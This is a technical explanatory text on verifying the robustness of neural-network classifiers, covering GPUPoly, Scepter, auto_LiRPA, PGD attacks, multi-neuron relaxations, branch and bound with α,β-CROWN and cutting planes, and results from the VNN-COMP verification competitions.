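GPUPoly, a verifier by Müller and colleagues, runs DeepPoly on a graphics processor. These processors multiply large matrices quickly but have limited memory, 16 GB in these experiments. A full coefficient matrix between two layers of 65,536 neurons takes 17 GB, so it would not fit.

GPUPoly therefore stores only the coefficients that can differ from zero. A neuron's dependence set contains the neurons of an earlier layer that can influence it. In a convolutional network, this set is a square window that includes all channels. Suppose back-substitution has reached a window of width W, and the next convolution on the way back has filters of width f and stride s. The new width is

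W′ = (W − 1)·s + f.

The formula holds because the filters for the first and last neurons in the window start (W − 1)·s positions apart, and the last filter covers f positions.

In an example from the GPUPoly paper, back-substitution starts at a single neuron, so the dependence set has width W = 1. Going back through a convolution with 3 × 3 filters and stride 1 increases the width to 3, and going back through another with 2 × 2 filters and stride 1 increases it to (3 − 1)·1 + 2 = 4. The layer reached has two channels, so the dependence set contains 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 of its 72 neurons.

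In a layer with 64 channels and 32 × 32 positions, the saving is larger. Every 3 × 3 convolution with stride 1 adds 2 to the width, so after five of them the dependence set contains 11 × 11 × 64 = 7,744 neurons instead of 65,536. The coefficient matrix shrinks from 17 GB to 2 GB. After sixteen such convolutions, the width is 33, and a neuron in the middle of the map depends on the whole map. Dependence sets therefore save the most memory when there are few convolutions. A stride of 2 reduces the saving faster because it roughly doubles the width.

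GPUPoly packs the coefficients of each dependence set into a small dense matrix, so the processor does not multiply zeros unnecessarily. If the matrix for a whole layer still does not fit into memory, GPUPoly processes the layer's neurons in groups. It also stores every coefficient as an interval to account for rounding errors, which doubles the memory it needs.

### Early termination

GPUPoly also skips back-substitutions that cannot improve the result. If a ReLU is stable, its rule is already exact, so a tighter input range would not change the rule.

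The program first computes all ranges with boxes, then runs back-substitution only for the neurons whose ReLUs could still be unstable. During back-substitution, it regularly recomputes these neurons' ranges and drops a neuron once its ReLU is proven stable. After finishing a layer, it uses the tighter ranges to update the boxes of the later layers.

For instance, suppose Example A continues with ReLU(c − 5). Boxes bound c by [0, 4], so the input of this ReLU is at most −1 and GPUPoly skips the back-substitution. If the example continues with ReLU(c − 3.5) instead, boxes bound the input by [−3.5, 0.5]. This leaves the ReLU unstable, so GPUPoly has to run the back-substitution.

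According to Müller and colleagues, GPUPoly is as precise as the original DeepPoly. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with 230,000 neurons, trained using certified training, the older CPU program took a median of 309 seconds per image, and GPUPoly took 4.5 milliseconds.

### GPUPoly on residual networks

Müller and colleagues tested GPUPoly on six residual networks with the first 1,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set. They discarded the images that a network misclassified and tried to prove robustness for the rest. Two of the networks were trained against attacks, and the other four were trained with DiffAI, a form of certified training.

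| Network | Neurons | Training | ε | Classified correctly | Proved by CROWN-IBP | Proved by GPUPoly | Median time, GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | Attacks | 1/500 | 768 | 0 | 651 | 11.7 s |
| ResNet-18 | 558,000 | Attacks | 1/500 | 823 | 0 | 648 | 397 s |
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | Certified | 8/255 | 371 | 203 | 244 | 4.03 ms |
| SkipNet-18 | 558,000 | Certified | 8/255 | 321 | 114 | 260 | 16.5 ms |
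| ResNet-18 | 558,000 | Certified | 8/255 | 372 | 138 | 268 | 16.9 ms |
| ResNet-34 | 967,000 | Certified | 8/255 | 356 | 126 | 229 | 34.5 ms |

On ResNet-34, GPUPoly proved robustness for 229 of the 1,000 images and CROWN-IBP for 126. GPUPoly's certified accuracy was therefore 22.9 per cent, compared with the 35.6 per cent of images that the network classified correctly. The ResNet-18 trained against attacks had a much higher certified accuracy, 64.8 per cent, but on a far smaller ball, with a radius of 1/500. That radius is about half the smallest step between pixel values in an 8-bit image, so the ball around such an image contains no other 8-bit image.

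CROWN-IBP proved nothing on the two networks trained against attacks, because the box ranges it uses in the middle layers are too wide there. It took 5 to 60 seconds per image, but these times are a poor measure of the method's speed, since Müller and colleagues had to write their own version for residual networks and left out many optimizations.

On smaller networks, the published implementation of CROWN-IBP could be used. Over the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, CROWN-IBP again proved nothing on three networks with ordinary training, while GPUPoly proved robustness in 20,695 cases. The two methods were almost equal on a large MNIST network trained with CROWN-IBP, where at ε = 0.3 CROWN-IBP proved robustness for 9,332 images and GPUPoly for 9,338. CROWN-IBP was about fifteen times faster on that network.

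### Why certified training makes the analysis faster

GPUPoly analysed the ResNet-18 with certified training about 23,000 times faster than the one trained against attacks, although the first network's ball had almost 16 times the radius. Certified training leaves few unstable ReLUs, even when the ranges are computed with boxes, so early termination removes most of the back-substitutions.

In the Scepter paper, Singh and colleagues later isolated this effect by running GPUPoly with and without early termination on two ResNet-18 networks. Without early termination, GPUPoly took 97 seconds per image on the network with certified training and 99 seconds on the one trained against attacks. With it, the times fell to 0.2 and 36 seconds. The training method therefore barely changed how long the full analysis took, but it greatly affected how much of the analysis GPUPoly could skip.

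In a poster on GPUPoly, Müller and colleagues report no speed-up over DeepPoly on networks trained against attacks. The later experiment showed a 2.7-fold speed-up, probably because it used a much smaller radius of 0.00004, at which more ReLUs are stable.

In a network with certified training, early termination works almost immediately on most images, but on a few it fails and the analysis takes orders of magnitude longer. The median of 34.5 milliseconds for ResNet-34 therefore cannot be multiplied by the number of images to estimate the time for a whole test set.

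### Analysing any computation graph

GPUPoly has separate hand-written algorithms for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks. auto_LiRPA, a software library based on the work of Xu and colleagues, is more general. It accepts networks defined in PyTorch and treats them as graphs of operations. Each type of operation has its own bounding rule, and the library combines the rules in the order that skip connections require. A new architecture needs no new derivation if all its operations already have rules.

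A user can specify a perturbation at any node of the graph, such as a network's weights, not just at the input image. The perturbation need not be a ball. PyTorch can differentiate the resulting bounds automatically, so a training program can include them in its loss.

General tensor software initially needed too much memory to run the full analysis on large networks. In 2021, Müller and colleagues found that an existing PyTorch implementation of CROWN ran out of memory on most of their networks. auto_LiRPA now saves memory by storing convolutional coefficients as small patches. In the Scepter experiments, it completed DeepPoly on ResNet-18 in about 15 seconds per image on an 80 GB GPU, but it did not complete ResNet-34.

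### Generating programs from written rules

Adding a new abstract domain to such a library still requires writing efficient tensor code, which operates on whole arrays of numbers. ConstraintFlow is a language for describing an analysis without writing this code. The user gives the rules for one representative neuron. For DeepPoly, the user declares two linear bounds and two numbers per neuron, then gives a rule for each kind of layer. To express back-substitution, the user specifies in a built-in construct the direction through the network, the order of the neurons, the replacement for each neuron and the point at which to stop. ConstraintFlow also lets users verify that their rules are sound.

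ConstraintFlow could not originally run these descriptions on real networks. Neuton, a compiler by Singh and colleagues, translates them into programs that process whole layers at once. Its eight analyses take 11 to 67 lines each, and DeepPoly takes 27.

The translation has to infer array operations that the description for one neuron leaves out. Suppose it has to multiply the vector (1, 2) by a 2 × 2 matrix of ones, entry by entry. Repeating the vector as rows gives a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (1, 2), while repeating it as columns gives one with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). Both run without an error, but only one matches the description, and using the wrong one can make the bounds unsound. Neuton avoids this by recording what each dimension of an array represents, such as the neurons of the current layer or the coefficients of a bound.

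A direct translation would also create huge intermediate arrays. For a layer with m neurons in a network with n neurons, one step of back-substitution would copy the coefficients into an m × n × n array, multiply, and add. With m = 500 and n = 3,000, the array has 4.5 billion entries. Neuton detects this pattern and replaces it with a single matrix product, whose result has 1.5 million entries.

Neuton stores the matrices in blocks that correspond to the network's layers. The block for a ReLU layer contains only its diagonal, and the block for a convolution contains only the shared filter weights. Singh and colleagues found that the programs were 11 times slower on average without the block format, 26 times slower without the rewriting of patterns, and 30 times slower without either.

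Singh and colleagues also prove that the generated code gives every neuron the same abstract value as the original description. A soundness proof for the description therefore also applies to the generated code, assuming the basic array operations work correctly. On ordinary processors, Neuton's DeepPoly program was on average 13 times faster than ERAN, an older hand-written library, but ran at 0.73 times the speed of auto_LiRPA.

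The short descriptions make it easy to try new combinations. One new analysis, ZID, uses zonotopes in the early layers, boxes in the middle and DeepPoly in the last layer. It proved an average of 51 per cent of properties on 32 networks, about midway between boxes and DeepPoly. It was faster than DeepPoly on every network. SkipPoly, another new analysis, substitutes through two layers at a time. It matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 networks and was at least as fast on half of them.

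### What Scepter computes in advance

A program generated by Neuton works for any network, so it must determine the structure of each coefficient matrix while it runs. It finds the blocks that overlap, determines the form of their product and chooses the operation to compute it. The main processor does this work, while the graphics processor often has to wait.

Much of this work depends only on the architecture. Scepter does it once and generates a specialized program that contains the remaining numerical operations. Users can run the program with different weights, images and radii, as long as the architecture and the shapes of the input and batch stay the same.

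One small example in the Scepter paper is a network with seven inputs, a convolution of width 3, five ReLUs and another convolution of width 3 with three outputs. The last convolution uses the same three weights for every output, but substituting through the ReLUs gives each output its own three coefficients, or nine in total. Substituting through the first convolution widens each output's row to (3 − 1)·1 + 3 = 5 coefficients. Scepter can determine these sizes and choose the operations before it receives any weights or input bounds.

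The general DeepPoly program repeats back-substitution in a loop while some coefficient is nonzero, so its next step depends on the numbers it computes. Scepter instead uses the network's connections to find every neuron that could have a nonzero coefficient, and substitutes for all of them. Any extra substitutions have coefficient 0, so they don't change the bound. Early termination depends on the computed ranges, so Scepter still checks for it at run time.

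Singh and colleagues prove that, in exact arithmetic, the specialized program returns the same bounds as the general one for all weights and input regions of the fixed shapes. Specialization therefore loses no precision, and if the general analysis is sound, so is the specialized one. The theorem does not cover rounding, so later optimization can still change the computed result slightly, for instance by reordering additions.

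To save memory, Scepter can also analyse the neurons of a layer in groups and discard each group's large coefficient matrices once it has computed those neurons' ranges. When running the DeepPoly analysis, Scepter used on average 3.1 times less graphics memory than Neuton and 1.4 times less than auto_LiRPA.

### Scepter's results

Singh and colleagues tested eight analyses on 44 networks, from small fully connected ones to two with millions of neurons. They used a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory and limited each run to 1,000 seconds. The largest network, VGG-16, is a convolutional network without skip connections that classifies photographs from ImageNet. The second largest, ResNet-50, classifies the smaller images of CIFAR-10. The table gives Scepter's time per image.

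| Network | Neurons | ε | Boxes | CROWN-IBP | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained against attacks | 558,080 | 0.00004 | 0.08 s | 0.09 s | 20.8 s | 8.4 s |
| ResNet-34, certified training | 967,680 | 0.001 | 0.12 s | 0.13 s | Not completed | 45 s |
| ResNet-50, trained against attacks | 2,940,928 | 0.00004 | 0.13 s | 0.16 s | Not completed | 190 s |
| VGG-16 | 13,555,712 | 0.000075 | 2.4 s | 2.4 s | Not completed | 909 s |

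No program other than Scepter completed the full DeepPoly analysis on ResNet-50 or VGG-16. GPUPoly completed the version with early termination on ResNet-50, but it took 664 seconds per image, compared with 99 for Scepter. The largest network on which Scepter completed DeepZ was ResNet-18, where DeepZ was slower than DeepPoly. ResNet-18 still had almost eight times as many neurons as the largest network on which another program completed DeepZ.

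Scepter's speed advantage depends on the size of the network. The next table shows how many times faster it ran DeepPoly, as a geometric mean over the networks that both programs completed. IVAN is another hand-written library.

| Compared with | All shared networks | Networks with 100,000 to 1 million neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neuton | 30.7× | 30.7× |
| IVAN | 22.3× | None completed by IVAN |
| GPUPoly | 6.57× | 9.32× |
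| auto_LiRPA | 5.69× | 1.95× |

Of the 44 networks, 28 are small, so small networks dominate the overall means. On ResNet-18, Scepter was less than twice as fast as auto_LiRPA, because most of the time there goes to numerical work that Scepter cannot remove. In a separate test with ten networks, specialization alone made Neuton's DeepPoly program 10.6 times faster, and compiling the specialized code made it another 1.8 times faster.

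### Bounds and proofs on ResNet-50

Singh and colleagues write that Scepter "certifies both" ResNet-50 and VGG-16. However, they report only running times and completed analyses for these networks, not the number of images for which the bounds proved robustness. The experiment therefore shows that DeepPoly can compute bounds for a ResNet-50 but gives no certified accuracy.

The radius was also extremely small, at 0.00004 for pixel values from 0 to 1. This is about a hundredth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, and one fiftieth of the radius that Müller and colleagues used for their ResNet-18 trained against attacks. Even a proof for every test image would provide little evidence of robustness to visible changes or to changes that an ordinary image file can store.

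The analysis of ResNet-50 would probably also have finished, in a similar time, with a larger ball around each CIFAR-10 image, because full DeepPoly performs nearly the same operations whatever the radius. On ResNet-18, Scepter took about 8 seconds per image both at a radius of 0.00004 and, for the network with certified training, at 0.001. However, a larger ball would give looser bounds, which are less likely to prove robustness. At 190 seconds per image, 1,000 images would take about 53 hours on one graphics processor.

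Scepter did prove new properties on smaller networks that control physical systems. In one test, Singh and colleagues tried to verify 80 stability properties of a neural controller for a drone with four rotors. They repeatedly divided the input region into smaller parts and ran DeepPoly on each. This procedure solved 12 cases within 25 seconds each when auto_LiRPA computed the bounds, and all 80 within 19 seconds each when Scepter did. Scepter analysed a median of 6.27 million parts per second.

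## When the analysis cannot decide

When an analysis returns "unknown", a verifier can continue in three ways. It can run an attack, which quickly disproves robustness if it finds a counterexample. It can tighten the bounds. If both fail, it can split the problem into cases that are easier to bound. Splitting eventually decides any robustness property of a ReLU network, but it may take far too long. Most verifiers work in this order because the later steps require more computation.

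In a variant of Example A, c is again the score of a rival class, but the correct class's fixed score is 2.5 instead of 3.5. Since c is at most 2, the margin is at least 0.5 and the classification is robust. But a single pass of any analysis described so far returns "unknown". Boxes give an upper bound of 4 on c, and zonotopes, constrained zonotopes and linear bounds all give 3, so the best lower bound these analyses can prove on the margin is −0.5.

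### Looking for a counterexample

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the ball. At each step, it computes the gradient of a margin, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the margin, and returns any pixel that has left the ball to the nearest allowed value.

Suppose PGD starts at x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.1 in Example A, with steps of 0.25. Both ReLUs are active there, so c = 2x₁ and only x₁ affects the margin. Four steps take x₁ to its limit of 1, where c = 2 and the margin is 0.5. This is the true minimum, but the attack doesn't prove it. Together, the attack and the analysis show only that the smallest margin lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

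If the search starts at x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = 0.1 instead, both ReLUs return 0 at every nearby point, so the gradient is zero and the search never moves. Attacks therefore restart from many random points. One competition benchmark's designers used 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each to remove images with adversarial examples.

A plain attack was enough to find many of the counterexamples in the 2026 verification competition. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with optimized slopes, and never splits. In the main track, Ladner and colleagues report 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs for SuperSimple, compared with 1,182 and 1,982 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple found 85 per cent as many counterexamples but only 27 per cent as many proofs, although it ran without a graphics processor, which may have reduced its number of proofs.

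A failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness. The benchmark SoundnessBench contains networks with counterexamples designed to be hard for PGD to find. SuperSimple found none of them in 2026, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

### Optimizing the slopes

The lower line αx ≤ ReLU(x) is sound for every α between 0 and 1, so a verifier is free to choose the slopes that give the best bound on a particular margin. α-CROWN chooses them by gradient ascent:

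1. Start with the slopes from the area rule and compute a lower bound on the margin by back-substitution.
2. Differentiate this bound with respect to every slope.
3. Move each slope a small step in the direction that raises the bound, and clip it to [0, 1].
4. Compute the bound again, and stop if it is positive.

Every bound computed during the search is sound, so the search can stop before it reaches the best slopes. In Example B, the lower bound on the margin is α − 0.25, so gradient ascent from DeepPoly's choice of α = 0 proves robustness once α exceeds 0.25.

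The best slopes depend on the property. A large α helps in Example B, but a small one helps in Example A if c is the correct class's score. In that case, gradient ascent on α can raise CROWN's lower bound on c from −2 to 0, the exact minimum of c.

α-CROWN also optimizes the slopes behind the ranges of the intermediate layers, because tighter ranges improve the upper lines, which have no free slope. Each step of the ascent has to repeat the back-substitution and differentiate it, so twenty steps take more than twenty times as long as a single pass.

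This is enough on easy benchmarks. SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 instances in a malware-classification benchmark without splitting. In Example A, however, optimizing the slopes does not help against the score 2.5, because the upper bound c ≤ ½a + ½b + 2 uses only the upper lines and the ranges of a and b are already exact.

### The limit of treating each ReLU alone

Boxes, zonotopes and linear bounds all approximate each ReLU in a layer separately, relating its output only to its own input.

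The tightest convex rule for a single ReLU is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). It combines both lower lines, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, with the upper line. No convex rule can be tighter because every convex shape that contains the graph of the ReLU on [l, u] also contains this triangle.

In Example A, take x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which gives a = b = 1. The triangle for the range [−2, 2] allows an output of 1.5 at an input of 1, so it allows c = 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. Any analysis that uses a separate convex rule for each ReLU must therefore give an upper bound of at least 3, one more than the true maximum.

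The impossible value c = 3 comes from averaging. The point (1, 1.5) is a weighted average of two points on the ReLU's graph, (2, 2) with weight ¾ and (−2, 0) with weight ¼. For c to reach 3 this way, a and b would each have to equal 2 for three quarters of the total weight. But b is 0 whenever a is 2, so the two averages cannot occur together, and separate rules for a and b cannot express this constraint.

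In 2019, Salman and colleagues described this limit as a convex relaxation barrier and tested how much it matters on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Solving the linear program with the full triangles exactly took more than 22 years of processor time, but closed little of the gap between the bounds of faster verifiers and the results of PGD attacks. For given input ranges, α-CROWN with the best slopes reaches the same value as this linear program, so optimizing the slopes better cannot get past the barrier.

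### Constraints on several ReLUs

A constraint that involves both ReLUs solves Example A. Since a + b = 2x₁ and a − b = 2x₂, both a + b and a − b lie between −2 and 2, which is equivalent to |a| + |b| ≤ 2. A ReLU's output never exceeds the absolute value of its input, so

c = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) ≤ |a| + |b| ≤ 2.

This is the exact maximum, and it proves a margin of 0.5 against the score 2.5.

The verifiers kPoly and PRIMA derive such constraints automatically. The basic method has four steps:

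1. Choose a small group of k unstable ReLUs in one layer, and bound sums and differences of their inputs as well as each input separately.
2. Cut the resulting polyhedron wherever an input is zero. This gives up to 2^k pieces, and all k ReLUs are linear on each piece.
3. Compute the convex hull of the pieces, with the inputs and outputs of the ReLUs as coordinates.
4. Add the inequalities that describe this hull to the linear program for the margin.

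In Example A, the possible pairs (a, b) form a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The two cuts divide it into four triangles that meet at the origin. Since c is linear on each triangle, its maximum is at a corner of one of the triangles. Its values are 2, 2, 0 and 0 at the corners of the diamond and 0 at the origin, which again gives c ≤ 2.

The number of pieces doubles with each ReLU added to a group, and the number of possible groups also grows quickly with group size. A layer with 1,000 unstable ReLUs has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. A verifier therefore has to use small groups and select only some of them. PRIMA also approximates the convex hulls so that it can handle more groups.

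### What multi-neuron constraints cannot express

Even the exact convex hull of a whole layer is not always enough. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 that computes

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ − ReLU(h₁ − h₂).

Since h₁ − h₂ = x, the output y is always 0. The possible pairs (h₁, h₂) form two line segments, from (0, 1) to (0, 0) and from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Any convex shape that contains both segments also contains (½, ½), the midpoint of (0, 1) and (1, 0). At that point y = ½ − ReLU(0) = ½. An analysis that passes one convex shape from the first layer to the second therefore cannot prove an upper bound on y below ½, however many neurons it treats together.

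A convex hull over both layers jointly would give y = 0 here, but this method also fails on deeper networks. Mao, Zhang and Vechev proved in 2024 that multi-neuron relaxations remain incomplete even if they use the exact convex hull over any fixed number of neurons and layers.

They also proved that a multi-neuron relaxation becomes complete if we either add a polynomial number of suitably designed ReLUs to the network or divide the input region into suitable convex parts. Adding ReLUs cannot make single-neuron relaxations complete. In the small network above, dividing the input region into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 is enough, because every ReLU is stable and y is exactly 0 on each part.

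### Branch and bound

Branch and bound divides a problem into cases until the bounds decide each one. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole ball, and repeats the following steps:

1. Take a case from the list and compute a lower bound on the margin.
2. If the bound is positive, the case is proved and needs no further work.
3. Otherwise, look for a counterexample in the case. If there is one, the whole property is false.
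4. If the case is still undecided, split it into two and add both to the list.

When the list is empty, the classification is robust.

The most common split for image classifiers is on an unstable ReLU with input z. In one case z ≥ 0 and the ReLU returns z, and in the other z ≤ 0 and it returns 0, so neither case needs an approximation of that ReLU. Once no unstable ReLUs remain, the margin is an affine function on a polyhedron, and a linear program computes its exact minimum. Branch and bound on ReLUs is therefore complete. In the worst case, u unstable ReLUs lead to 2^u cases, which is about a trillion for 40 ReLUs. The method is practical only if the bounds decide most cases after a few splits.

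The choice of ReLU matters because some approximations cause much more error than others. The upper line exceeds the ReLU by up to 1 on the input range [−2, 2], but by less than 0.1 on [−5, 0.1]. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes the verifier NeVer2 as choosing unstable ReLUs in early layers or using the area of the approximation as a guide.

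The benchmark Relusplitter makes verification harder by replacing a network with an equivalent one that has more unstable ReLUs. For example, a ReLU whose input z lies between 1 and 3 is stable and returns z. The expression 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. In 2026, α,β-CROWN still proved all 96 of the benchmark's properties that at least one tool proved, while SuperSimple, which does not split, proved 28.

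A verifier can also split the inputs, for instance by halving the range of one. This narrows every range in the network and may stabilize many ReLUs at once. It works well when there are few inputs. The ACAS Xu aircraft networks have five, and their 186 standard properties originally took between seconds and days each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools solved all of them with a limit of 116 seconds per property. For a CIFAR-10 image, however, halving the range of every pixel value once would create 2^3072 parts. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small networks and ReLUs on larger ones.

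Both kinds of split create many similar cases, which a graphics processor can bound in parallel. Faster bounding therefore allows more splits in the same time, as Singh and colleagues found with the drone controller.

### Example A in three cases

Against the score 2.5, two splits are enough to prove Example A. The first split is on a:

- If a ≤ 0, then ReLU(a) = 0 and c = ReLU(b). Since b is at most 2, c is at most 2 and the margin is at least 0.5. This case is proved.
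- If a ≥ 0, then ReLU(a) = a. The upper line for the other ReLU gives c ≤ a + ½b + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which reaches 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. The lower bound on the margin is still −0.5.

The first split therefore settles one case and does nothing for the other. Splitting the second case on b completes the proof:

- If a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, then c = a + b = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- If a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0, then c = a, which is also at most 2.

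| Case | Score c | Upper bound on c | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ball | ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) | 3 | −0.5 |
| a ≤ 0 | ReLU(b) | 2 | 0.5 |
| a ≥ 0 | a + ReLU(b) | 3 | −0.5 |
| a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 | a + b | 2 | 0.5 |
| a ≥ 0, b ≤ 0 | a | 2 | 0.5 |

The three final cases cover the whole ball, so the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere. The verifier computed five bounds, including the two that failed.

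### Using the split as a constraint

In these three cases, replacing each split ReLU with its exact value was enough. Often the verifier must also use the assumption about the sign of z.

In Example B, the output is y = x − ReLU(x), and the correct class has the fixed score 0.75. With α = 0 the analysis fails, so we split on x. For x ≥ 0, y is exactly 0. For x ≤ 0, the ReLU returns 0 and y = x. If the verifier ignores the assumption x ≤ 0 and maximizes x over the original ball, it gets y ≤ 1 and a margin of −0.25, the same as before the split.

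In Example B we could simply shorten the input range to [−1, 0]. In a deep network, however, z is a function of many pixels, and the inputs with z ≤ 0 do not generally form a box. β-CROWN instead includes the assumption in the bound through a multiplier β ≥ 0. When x ≤ 0, the term −βx is never negative, so adding it gives a valid upper bound:

y = x ≤ x − βx = (1 − β)x.

The maximum over the ball is |1 − β|. Setting β = 1 gives the exact bound y ≤ 0, and any β between 0.25 and 1.75 proves robustness.

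To bound a margin from below, β-CROWN adds βz in the case z ≤ 0 and subtracts it in the case z ≥ 0, where β is a multiplier for the split. Each split changes only one coefficient in the back-substitution, so even many splits add little work to a pass. The verifier optimizes the multipliers and the slopes α together by gradient ascent. Any non-negative β gives a sound bound, so the search can stop early.

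α,β-CROWN, whose name refers to these two sets of parameters, combines both methods with the software library auto_LiRPA. For smaller networks it can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, which does its own splitting.

### Cutting planes and clipping

A cutting plane is an inequality that removes part of the approximation without removing any real counterexample. The joint constraint ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) ≤ 2 from Example A is one. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes to back-substitution, again with a multiplier for each. For β between 0 and 1,

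c ≤ c + β(2 − c) = (1 − β)c + 2β ≤ 3(1 − β) + 2β = 3 − β.

The first step uses the cutting plane c ≤ 2, and the last step uses the old bound c ≤ 3. With β = 1, the result is 2, so the verifier proves the property without splitting.

The remaining problem is how to find useful cutting planes. BICCOS derives them from cases that branch and bound has already proved, which avoids an external mixed-integer solver and makes the method usable on large networks. Let s_a be 1 if a is positive and 0 if it is negative, and define s_b in the same way for b. Suppose the verifier has proved the case in which a and b are both positive. Any remaining counterexample must then satisfy

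s_a + s_b ≤ 1.

In the approximation, s_a and s_b can take any values between 0 and 1, with ReLU(a) ≤ 2s_a and ReLU(b) ≤ 2s_b. Adding these bounds gives c ≤ 2(s_a + s_b) ≤ 2. Proving one case therefore settles all the others in Example A.

BICCOS also tries to strengthen each cutting plane by dropping assumptions that the proof didn't need. If a case with ten splits can still be proved with only three of them, the resulting inequality excludes 2⁷ = 128 times as many combinations of signs. NeuralSAT, another verifier, uses a related technique from logic solvers, in which each failed search adds a clause that prevents the solver from repeating it.

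Clip-and-Verify, added to α,β-CROWN in 2025, removes the parts of a case that a linear bound has already proved. In Example A, back-substitution gives c ≤ x₁ + 2, so the margin against 2.5 is at least 0.5 − x₁, which is positive wherever x₁ < 0.5. A counterexample could exist only for x₁ between 0.5 and 1, so the other three quarters of the ball needs no further analysis.

On the remaining quarter, a and b each range over [−0.5, 2] instead of [−2, 2]. The upper lines become 0.8a + 0.4 and 0.8b + 0.4, which gives

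c ≤ 0.8(a + b) + 0.8 = 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

The margin is at least 0.1, so a second pass on the clipped region proves the property without splitting a ReLU. The developers report that clipping reduced the problem size and the total running time by more than half in stability proofs for neural controllers.

### Residual networks in the verification competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP tests these methods on two benchmarks of residual networks. The cifar100 benchmark has two networks for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and the tinyimagenet benchmark has one for Tiny ImageNet. Each network has eight residual blocks, 17 or 19 convolutions, two fully connected layers and between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. The larger cifar100 network is almost identical to a standard ResNet-18.

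Each benchmark has 200 instances, one per randomly selected image, with a time limit of 100 seconds per instance. The cifar100 benchmark uses 100 images for each network, and tinyimagenet uses all 200 on its single network. The designers removed every image for which plain CROWN could prove robustness, and they kept a share of around 18 per cent with known adversarial examples to expose unsound tools. They also used CROWN to train the networks, so the results do not apply to networks with ordinary training. The 2025 and 2026 competition reports do not give the radii of the balls and refer to the 2022 report for such details.

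The next table gives the number of proofs plus the number of counterexamples that the organizers accepted. For 2025 it uses the scoring that allows small rounding differences in counterexamples. A dash means that a tool did not take part or solved no instance.

| Tool | cifar100, 2025 | cifar100, 2026 | tinyimagenet, 2025 | tinyimagenet, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100 + 29 | 127 + 33 | 137 + 38 | 139 + 38 |
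| Vibecheck | – | 125 + 33 | – | 139 + 39 |
| NeuralSAT | 87 + 25 | 104 + 33 | 116 + 37 | 100 + 36 |
| Bright | – | 89 + 33 | – | 104 + 36 |
| PyRAT | 61 + 25 | 88 + 31 | 68 + 35 | 75 + 35 |
| NNV | 171 + 0 | 93 + 12 | 0 + 1 | 80 + 10 |
| CORA | 0 + 10 | – | 0 + 5 | – |
| SuperSimple | – | 0 + 33 | – | 0 + 35 |

In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first overall, followed by NeuralSAT and the two zonotope tools, PyRAT and CORA. α,β-CROWN solved 64.5 per cent of the cifar100 instances and 87.5 per cent of the tinyimagenet instances, while PyRAT solved 43 and 51.5 per cent. CORA did not prove robustness for any image in these two benchmarks, so its fourth place came from others. NNV's 171 proofs on cifar100 are doubtful, because Kaulen and colleagues counted another 19 of its claimed proofs as wrong and one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.

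α,β-CROWN again came first overall in the July 2026 results, solving 80 per cent of cifar100 and 88.5 per cent of tinyimagenet. Vibecheck, a newcomer that Wehbe and Bak built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second, but solved one more tinyimagenet instance than α,β-CROWN. It combines zonotopes, slope optimization, a mixed-integer solver and branch and bound on a graphics processor. PyRAT stayed third, and CORA fell to sixth.

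The rise on cifar100 from 129 to 160 solved instances does not reliably measure progress, because the number of counterexamples also changed, which suggests that the two competitions used different images. PyRAT's gains may also be due to hardware, since it ran on a machine without a graphics processor in 2025 and on one with a graphics processor in 2026.

SuperSimple's results show how much these benchmarks depend on splitting or stronger constraints. SuperSimple found as many counterexamples on cifar100 as α,β-CROWN did, but it proved none of the 400 instances in the two benchmarks. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes and splits on ReLUs, proved 163.

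### How the choice of images changes the solved rate

Removing the images that plain CROWN can prove makes the solved rate much lower than it would be on all images. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images correctly, CROWN proves 700 of them, and a quick attack finds counterexamples for another 50. If a benchmark keeps only the remaining 250, a verifier that decides 150 of them has a solved rate of 60 per cent. With the 750 easy cases included, the rate would be 90 per cent.

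Keeping images with adversarial examples has the opposite effect and raises the solved rate, because attacks find most of these examples quickly. On cifar100 in 2026, SuperSimple reached a solved rate of 16.5 per cent without proving any image robust. If we leave out the 33 images with counterexamples, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of the other 167, or 76 per cent, and left 40 undecided. These rates can be used to rank verifiers on the same instances, but none is a certified accuracy.

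Another 2026 benchmark allows a direct comparison, because its designer first ran α,β-CROWN on complete test sets. It uses six convolutional networks without skip connections, all trained with certified training. With 10,000 images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 properties, or 5 per cent. The designer then chose ten properties per network: two that took at most 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that timed out.

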